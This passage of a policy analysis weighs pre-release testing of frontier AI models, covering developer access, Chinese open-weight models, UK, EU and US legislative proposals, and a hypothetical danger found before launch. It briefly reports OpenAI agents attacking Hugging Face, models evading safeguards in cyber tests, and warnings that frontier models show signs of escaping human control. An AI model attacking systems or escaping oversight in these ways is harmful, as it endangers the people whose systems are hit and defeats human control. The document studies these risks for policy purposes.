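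OpenAI kept working with outsiders after the dismissals. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range in November, before release, and the agreements with four assessors followed within days. OpenAI's conduct is therefore mixed, and the case against it concerns how freely its people can speak more than whether outsiders can test its models.

### Who has given access

Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have supported some form of outside scrutiny, but none is known to have admitted evaluators on the terms Amodei proposed. The table below shows developers' positions as of 7 December 2026. It leaves out Amazon, which has no known comparable public position, and the Chinese developers, whose situation is different.

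| Developer | Stated position | Known access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised ongoing, employee-like access; signed the White House accord | Six METR researchers working inside the company; work with SecureBio and Accenture; tests by AISI and CAISI, though AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release |
| OpenAI | Altman promised employee-level access; the company later offered testing during training; signed the accord | Agreements with four assessors; tests by AISI and CAISI before release |
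| Google DeepMind | Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body; Google signed the accord | Agreement with CAISI on testing before release; AISI has tested Gemini models |
| xAI | Musk supported Amodei's plan and wants rivals to test each other's models before release; signed the accord | Agreement with CAISI on testing before release |
| Microsoft | Nadella supports embedded evaluators; did not sign the accord | Agreement with CAISI on testing before release; joint research with AISI |
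| Meta | Signed the accord | None known |
| Nvidia | Signed the accord | None known |

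## Can the request reach Chinese developers and open-weight models?

An agreement with American developers alone would leave out many of the models people use. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Both a British hospital and someone trying to break into its computers can run these models. Metreweli told the Doha Forum that Chinese developers were "at the cutting edge of open-weight development", Lin reported.

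### Her proposals to Beijing

Metreweli also said the British and Chinese governments could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, "testing and evaluation", and the principle that humans must stay in control. She still described China as a challenge to Britain's security. Europeans TODAY noted that she announced no agreement or timetable. China backed the Bletchley Park declaration in 2023, but that declaration did not create a hotline.

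A hotline needs less trust than incident reporting or testing. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could have helped correct that without either side having to show the other a model. Incident reporting is harder because a government has to admit a failure at one of its own companies. Testing is harder still because foreigners would examine a valuable product before its launch.

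Beijing has already accepted part of this in talks with Washington. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, with talks due in November, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026) (in Chinese). Britain would need its own version of that channel. In ifeng's account, the agreement does not cover foreign testing of models, so Metreweli's request for testing asks Beijing for something new.

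### What changes when the weights are public

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warned that developers who publish a model's weights permanently give up the controls they would have if they kept the model on their own computers. They can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. A high refusal rate is therefore much less reassuring in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

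Open weights also make the timing of a test much more important. If testers find a problem in a closed model a week after launch, the developer can tighten a filter for every user the same day. If the model is open-weight, testers can still warn defenders, but the developer can't change the copies that people already have.

Open weights have advantages for safety too. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it turned to a Chinese open-weight model after commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, Hall reported. Users of a downloaded model also cannot be cut off from abroad, as Anthropic's customers were in June. This protects both hospitals and criminals that rely on such models.

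Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall he doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep powerful AI from malicious people, who could get comparable models elsewhere. This is a good argument against rules that bind only one country, and a reason for Metreweli to include Shanghai in her request. It is a weaker argument against testing, because defenders can learn from a test what to prepare for even if the developer then publishes the model.

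### How far behind are the open models?

In late 2026, the best open-weight models were about two to five months behind the best closed ones in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. ifeng's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) (in Chinese) cites Hugging Face's estimate of a two-to-five-month gap on some benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January.

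The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Beijing developer Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

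AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. In the first week of September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network in every completed run. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar hacking ability could be free to download by March or April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden jumps that closed models made in 2026. But some developer, quite possibly a Chinese one, may have to decide within months whether to publish such a model.

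### Tests of Chinese models so far

AISI and CAISI can download an open-weight model without the developer's permission, so their tests of Chinese models have usually come after release.

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, so the model was less likely to have seen the questions during training. CAISI's findings call for caution because it belongs to the government of a rival country, but it had committed to its tests in advance and so couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

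Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. It answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking or safeguards.

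CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and warned that its results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Misuse can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was a weaker attacker, but about 70 attempts with it would cost as much as one with Opus.

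Of these cases, Kimi K3 came closest to being tested before release. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the choice of tests. On a simulated network called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 attack steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent these attempts.

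Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, had done only somewhat better on the same network in April. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights anyway.

Other developers could still adapt Moonshot's timetable. They could offer a model as a service first, give outsiders a few weeks to test it, and publish the weights only after addressing the problems found. Launching the service might already count as release under Metreweli's wording, but the developer would still control every copy of the model, so the testing would happen before the weights were published, which can't be undone.

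### What China checks before a launch

Unlike Britain and the United States, China already requires a check before some AI services open to the public. Hogue-Spears described the main rules in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. The rules date from 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a government security assessment and file its algorithm before launch.

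The company assembles the evidence and files it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. During inspections, regulators look at where the training data came from, how the algorithm works, and what safety controls the company has. By April 2025, companies had filed 346 generative AI services. The regulator can take down a service that hasn't been filed, and app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

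These rules mostly cover content, including political content. Metreweli worried about what a model can do, such as helping with a weapon or attacking a power grid, and a chatbot could give politically acceptable answers and still be good at hacking. Hogue-Spears listed disclosure of advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities among the things Beijing could add to the existing filing. The rules also leave out research and internal tools. Since they regulate services rather than models, they apparently don't cover a developer that publishes weights without offering a service to the Chinese public.

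Some newer measures come closer to her concerns. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) describes ethics rules reported in April 2026 that require authorities to organise an expert review of research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, unless the project already has regulatory approval in its field. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, includes the risk of losing control of AI, but it is voluntary guidance. Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlighted the framework's call for a system of safety assessments and noted that the science of measuring AI risks is immature in China, as it is everywhere.

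The Chinese state is also building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that it addresses concerns such as data leaks and "hallucinations", false statements that models present as fact. A model could do well on tests for both and still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that it was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. ifeng reported that developers and operators would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities themselves. The agency also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", where companies can experiment under lighter rules. Standards that broad could include tests for dangerous capabilities before release, but the announcement did not commit the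 government to any.

A Chinese proposal from October deals more directly with open weights. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would control exports of 23 AI technologies, covering the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a model over the internet. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that it would ban exports of AI for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI for finding vulnerabilities. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

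Any strong programming model can probably write some malicious code, so officials would need to set a limit on this ability, and somebody would have to test the model against that limit before the developer published the weights. China could therefore end up with testing before release through export control rather than a safety law.

### What Chinese leaders and researchers say

At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for more open-source AI and cooperation across borders, and promised training for developing countries. Yildirim (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping Wants AI to Be Open to the World* that he also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was probably criticising Washington, which had barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models the month before,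 but a Chinese official could easily make the same objection to MI6's request.

Webster argued that Xi had endorsed both openness and control, and that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it presumably found the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. He thought a growing cyber threat to China's interests might change that. Chinese developers also have a practical reason to publish weights, because they are short of advanced chips and this makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. Keeping a model closed may therefore be a greater burden for them than for an American rival.

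Some leading Chinese researchers oppose the slower pace that Altman and Amodei have called for. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount." He wanted restrictions to focus on making AI trustworthy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). That position is compatible with Metreweli's request, because she asked for tests rather than a slowdown, and testing is one way to find out whether a model is trustworthy.

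Others in China share her fears. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to take the danger seriously in public, though it is not policy.

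### Letting foreign testers in

Secrecy is probably the biggest obstacle. In July, Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Hogue-Spears wrote that the talks included unreleased models, which Metreweli wants outsiders to test. A developer that took part in those talks would be unlikely to send its next model to London without the Chinese government's approval.

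The October proposal may allow a way round part of this, because it exempts access over the internet. Testers in Britain could send requests to a model that stayed on the developer's computers in China. But they would get only the most limited kind of access, and the developer could record every request, so AISI might not want to show a Chinese company its best hacking tests.

The mistrust on both sides is understandable. The request came from a foreign spy chief, and AISI has close ties to British security agencies. CAISI has counted how often DeepSeek's models repeat inaccurate Communist Party narratives, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* noted. Customers may find that useful, but a Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that the Americans were testing its politics as well as its safety. Beijing might also ask in return for access to unreleased American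 models, which the White House was reluctant in September to give even to Britain.

Chinese testers could do the work instead. Britain and China would agree on a set of tests, and each country's testers would run them on its own developers' models and share the results. Neither country would have to hand over an unreleased model. In November the planning agency called for countries to coordinate on disclosing vulnerabilities and to build trust in one another's AI systems, so China might at least consider a proposal like this.

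Britain would worry that a Chinese tester might hide a bad result. If the model was open-weight, AISI could check by downloading the published weights, running the same tests and comparing the scores. This would come too late to stop the release, but a tester that had lied would probably be caught and would struggle to be believed about the next model. China could not check British or American results on closed models this way, so it would have to rely more on trust.

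## Should testing before release be required by law?

In early December 2026 the British government opposed requiring testing by law, at least until other countries had agreed on common safeguards. Two parliamentary committees had pressed for new laws that autumn. Metreweli's speech added to the pressure, although she wanted developers to act without waiting for a law.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

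On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
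3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves good ends such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third aim is the closest to Metreweli's request, but looser. An expert could check how a developer manages risk without testing any particular model, and the wording doesn't require the check to come before release. Burnham described the experts to the MPs as "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Like Amodei's September offer, embedding experts would go further than Metreweli's request. AISI plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these should make the government's intention clearer.

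Burnham hopes G20 members will agree to the compact at their summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An open-weight model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra could be available by the spring, months before the summit. Burnham told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit.

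The G20 also has no power to enforce what its members agree. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain could lead but needed the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which makes it a sensible place to try, but either could weaken the text of an agreement or ignore it afterwards.

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, and gave no timetable. Ministers could add some requirements through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament, though he accepted that it doesn't fully deal with AI. That bill would toughen security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would place duties on hospitals that an AI system might attack, but wouldn't require developers to check beforehand whether their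 models could carry out such an attack.

### Parliament's calls for a bill

The MPs and peers who called for a law in September were concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Their report for the Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), describes harms such as sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It calls the existing law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some part of AI, but none coordinates the others. Developers can also pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to find or prevent a fault.

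The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and organisations that deploy AI.

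The committee's report discusses evaluation by regulators before a product reaches the market and prior approval for high-risk activities. These ideas could support what Metreweli wants, but the committee had different concerns. A test for unfair treatment of job applicants would not show whether a model could break into a power station, and a bill written only to protect people from biased decisions could leave out the dangers she described.

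Business Quarter reported that the government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. That doesn't address the complaint that nobody coordinates those regulators, and it is a weak answer on frontier models because AISI, which tests them, has no regulatory powers.

A second committee came much closer to her request. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Among other things, Britain lacks a legal power to obtain models, safety evidence before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wanted controls on how developers use models internally, and stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", such as the publication of a model's weights.

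The committee, led by its Labour chair Liam Byrne, argued that safety rules would help the economy because people won't adopt AI widely if they don't trust it. It thought that recent incidents had damaged that trust. It cited estimates from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, implying that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. The figure doesn't show how much of that gain depends on a testing law.

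Ministers have not ruled out legislation. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

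Narayan sounded less open to a law at Labour's autumn conference. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but training itself isn't banned.

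Developers train most frontier models abroad and then offer them to British customers, so the argument would not address the main issue even if Narayan were right. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

### What other governments require or propose

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate the model, attack it themselves to find weaknesses, reduce the serious risks and report serious incidents.

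The Act doesn't require developers to use an outside tester or get permission to launch. But companies that signed a 2025 code of practice on complying with it agreed to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

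The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act allowed the Commission to fine these developers from 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In practice, the Commission is more likely to use these powers after a launch than before one.

No US federal law requires testing before release. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, though a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), suggested that his position was shifting. On 9 October his AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

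Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, which the publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

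| System | Who tests | Can the government block a release? | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI, if the developer agrees | No | Voluntary |
| US | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Not under the testing agreements | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the code; the Commission can also test | No approval needed, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Law |
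| FRONTIER Act (US) | A new regulator would set up evaluations | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Proposal |
| MONITOR Act (US) | A new regulator would set up evaluations | Yes, and advanced models would need approval | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Discussion draft |

China already requires some services to pass a government check before launch, but the check is mostly about content. Of the systems in the table, the MONITOR Act comes closest to making Metreweli's request compulsory. It would also matter more than any British law, because most of the developers she was addressing are American.

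### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Speaking on the BBC the day after the Doha speech, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing. He warned that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law, and said no country could do it alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'*). He also said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

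A law would not remove the risks. His warning about access deserves a more careful answer because it combines two possible losses. British customers might lose a product, or AISI might lose early access to new models. Officials fear losing that early access, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cited.

The officials' fear that developers would stop cooperating with AISI is more plausible than the idea that OpenAI or Google would abandon Britain. A developer that stopped cooperating would lose only some free testing and a little goodwill, while one that stopped selling there would give up revenue and leave its customers to rivals. But the fear applies mainly to a badly designed law, since Parliament could make early access for AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. According to Constantin's summary, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms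 for AI sold there.

Some evidence supports him. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, made changes the authority wanted, and brought it back about four weeks later. Those changes, such as clearer privacy information, cost much less than holding back a finished model would. Still, a country smaller than Britain got a foreign developer to change its product, and lost access only briefly.

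A testing law is more likely to delay a model's release in Britain than to keep it out permanently. Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy, so a developer might launch elsewhere first and deal with British testers later. Reynolds argued that a law might leave Britain without the technology it needs to deal with the risks, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Even a delay could do real harm if, for example, a British hospital spent a month without a model that finds flaws in its software while attackers abroad were already using it.

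The American government could make a British law harder to comply with. If Britain had required testing before release in September, when the White House asked for American testers to go first, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to refuse that request, break British law or postpone their British launches. A British law would work much better if the American government agreed to it.

Business Quarter reported that Metreweli compared testing AI with the safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The comparison fits Byrne's argument better than Reynolds's, because those checks are compulsory and foreign manufacturers accept them in order to sell in Britain. She nevertheless asked developers for a voluntary norm. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a medicine has to enter the country physically, whereas a Briton can reach a foreign AI service over the internet or download a model's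 weights.

### Speed, candour and unsettled methods

Voluntary testing can begin quickly. METR started work inside Anthropic on 15 October, about a month after Amodei's offer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which means July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Developers might release several generations of models in that time. This delay is a good reason to accept Metreweli's request now, and also to start drafting a law now if one will eventually be necessary.

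A law that named a particular test would soon be out of date, because testing methods change quickly. OpenAI's Astra models have already beaten AISI's hardest cyber test. Parliament could instead require an independent test and let AISI choose and update it. The EU did something similar by putting broad duties in the Act and the details in a code. The business committee also wants more flexible regulation, though officials who can change the rules quickly need close supervision from Parliament.

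Cotra's objection to talk of audits is harder to answer. She wasn't arguing against a law, but if scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model would escape human control, a regulator has no good basis for passing or failing it. A tester that publishes evidence can say it is uncertain, but a regulator would still have to approve or refuse the launch, and a developer could challenge that decision in court.

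This is a reason to start with dangers that testers can measure. A legal limit on hacking ability is feasible sooner than one on the risk of losing control of an AI system. Officials would still have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, and whether strong safeguards make up for it.

Developers may also be more candid with a tester that has no power over them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been with AISI. If a finding could stop a launch worth billions of dollars, company lawyers might tell staff to hand over only what the law required. Parliament can compel a developer to supply a model much more easily than it can make engineers volunteer concerns that no test has yet confirmed.

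This is a drawback of requiring testing by law, although candour also has limits when testing is voluntary. Byrne reminded Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently removed much of the evidence from an evaluator's published work. A law could help by protecting employees who speak to testers. Byrne's committee identified the lack of such protection as another gap.

Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, appeared on the same BBC programme as Reynolds and called for a pause in AI training. A pause would stop developers from building more capable models, while a testing law would let them continue and might delay each release by a few weeks. Reynolds's point about competition between the United States and China is a much better argument against a British pause than against a British testing law.

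### Competition and refusals

Voluntary testing is least reliable when delaying a release would hurt the developer most. Suppose two developers have similar models ready, and each would need four weeks to test its model properly and fix any problems. If only one waits, its rival gets four weeks of customers and publicity. Each might prefer that both wait, but neither can be sure that the other will. Legally requiring both to test would remove most of that disadvantage.

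Amodei runs one of these companies and has asked governments to require testing of his rivals as well. He has a commercial interest in this, because Anthropic already pays for outside evaluation and a legal requirement would impose similar costs on competitors. He may still be right about the pressure. Burnham told the MPs that people in the industry had said to him that "intervention is needed", and that even they were becoming worried about the pace.

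An industry body such as the one Hassabis proposed might ease the pressure, but only among its members.

A British law could also reach Meta, xAI and Amazon, which do business in the country but have no known agreement with AISI, and this is one of the better arguments for requiring testing. The law would have little force against a Chinese developer that published weights from Beijing. Parliament could forbid British cloud companies from hosting an untested model, but it could not stop a criminal elsewhere from running one.

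The business committee also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". A duty to test would not fix this by itself. The law would also have to specify what happens after a bad result and who decides.

### A danger found a week before launch

Suppose an American developer plans to launch a closed model in a week. AISI's testers get around the model's safeguards and make it break into a realistic copy of a hospital's network. The developer thinks a proper repair would take a month, and a rival is about to launch a similar model.

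Under the present system, AISI, CAISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and ministers have no power to stop the launch. AISI can repeat the test to rule out a mistake, tell the developer how the attack worked, and warn the others. Burnham can telephone the company's chief executive. The centre can advise hospitals, though many couldn't fix their systems in a week.

The developer can wait a month, admit only vetted customers, add a quick filter, or launch on Monday as planned. A responsible company might well wait, but the launch goes ahead unless it acts, so anyone who wants a delay has seven days to persuade it. The US government has more influence, as its licence requirement in June showed, but restricting foreign customers might not be the right response to a fault in a model's safeguards.

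If British law required only a test, the developer would have complied by giving AISI the model, and could still launch on Monday. If the law also let a regulator halt deployment, the regulator could bar the company from offering the model in Britain until it had fixed the safeguards. The company could appeal, or launch only in other countries. Its British customers would have to wait, and an attacker abroad could still use the model against a British hospital.

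The British power would be most useful as a bargaining tool. A developer that wanted a worldwide launch might fix the model first to avoid an embarrassing ban in one of its larger markets. The EU could add pressure, since the AI Act already requires developers to reduce serious risks and lets the Commission demand a model's withdrawal.

Requiring approval under something like the MONITOR Act would make a much bigger difference. The developer couldn't lawfully release the model in its home market until the regulator agreed, and an official who needed more time could withhold approval. The rival would face the same rule, so waiting a month would put the developer at less of a disadvantage. But a mistaken or overworked regulator could hold back a safe and useful model. Congress could reduce that risk by setting deadlines for decisions and allowing fast appeals.

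If the developer were planning to publish the weights, a decision on Tuesday would come a day too late, even if the Commission ordered the company to take down its own copy.
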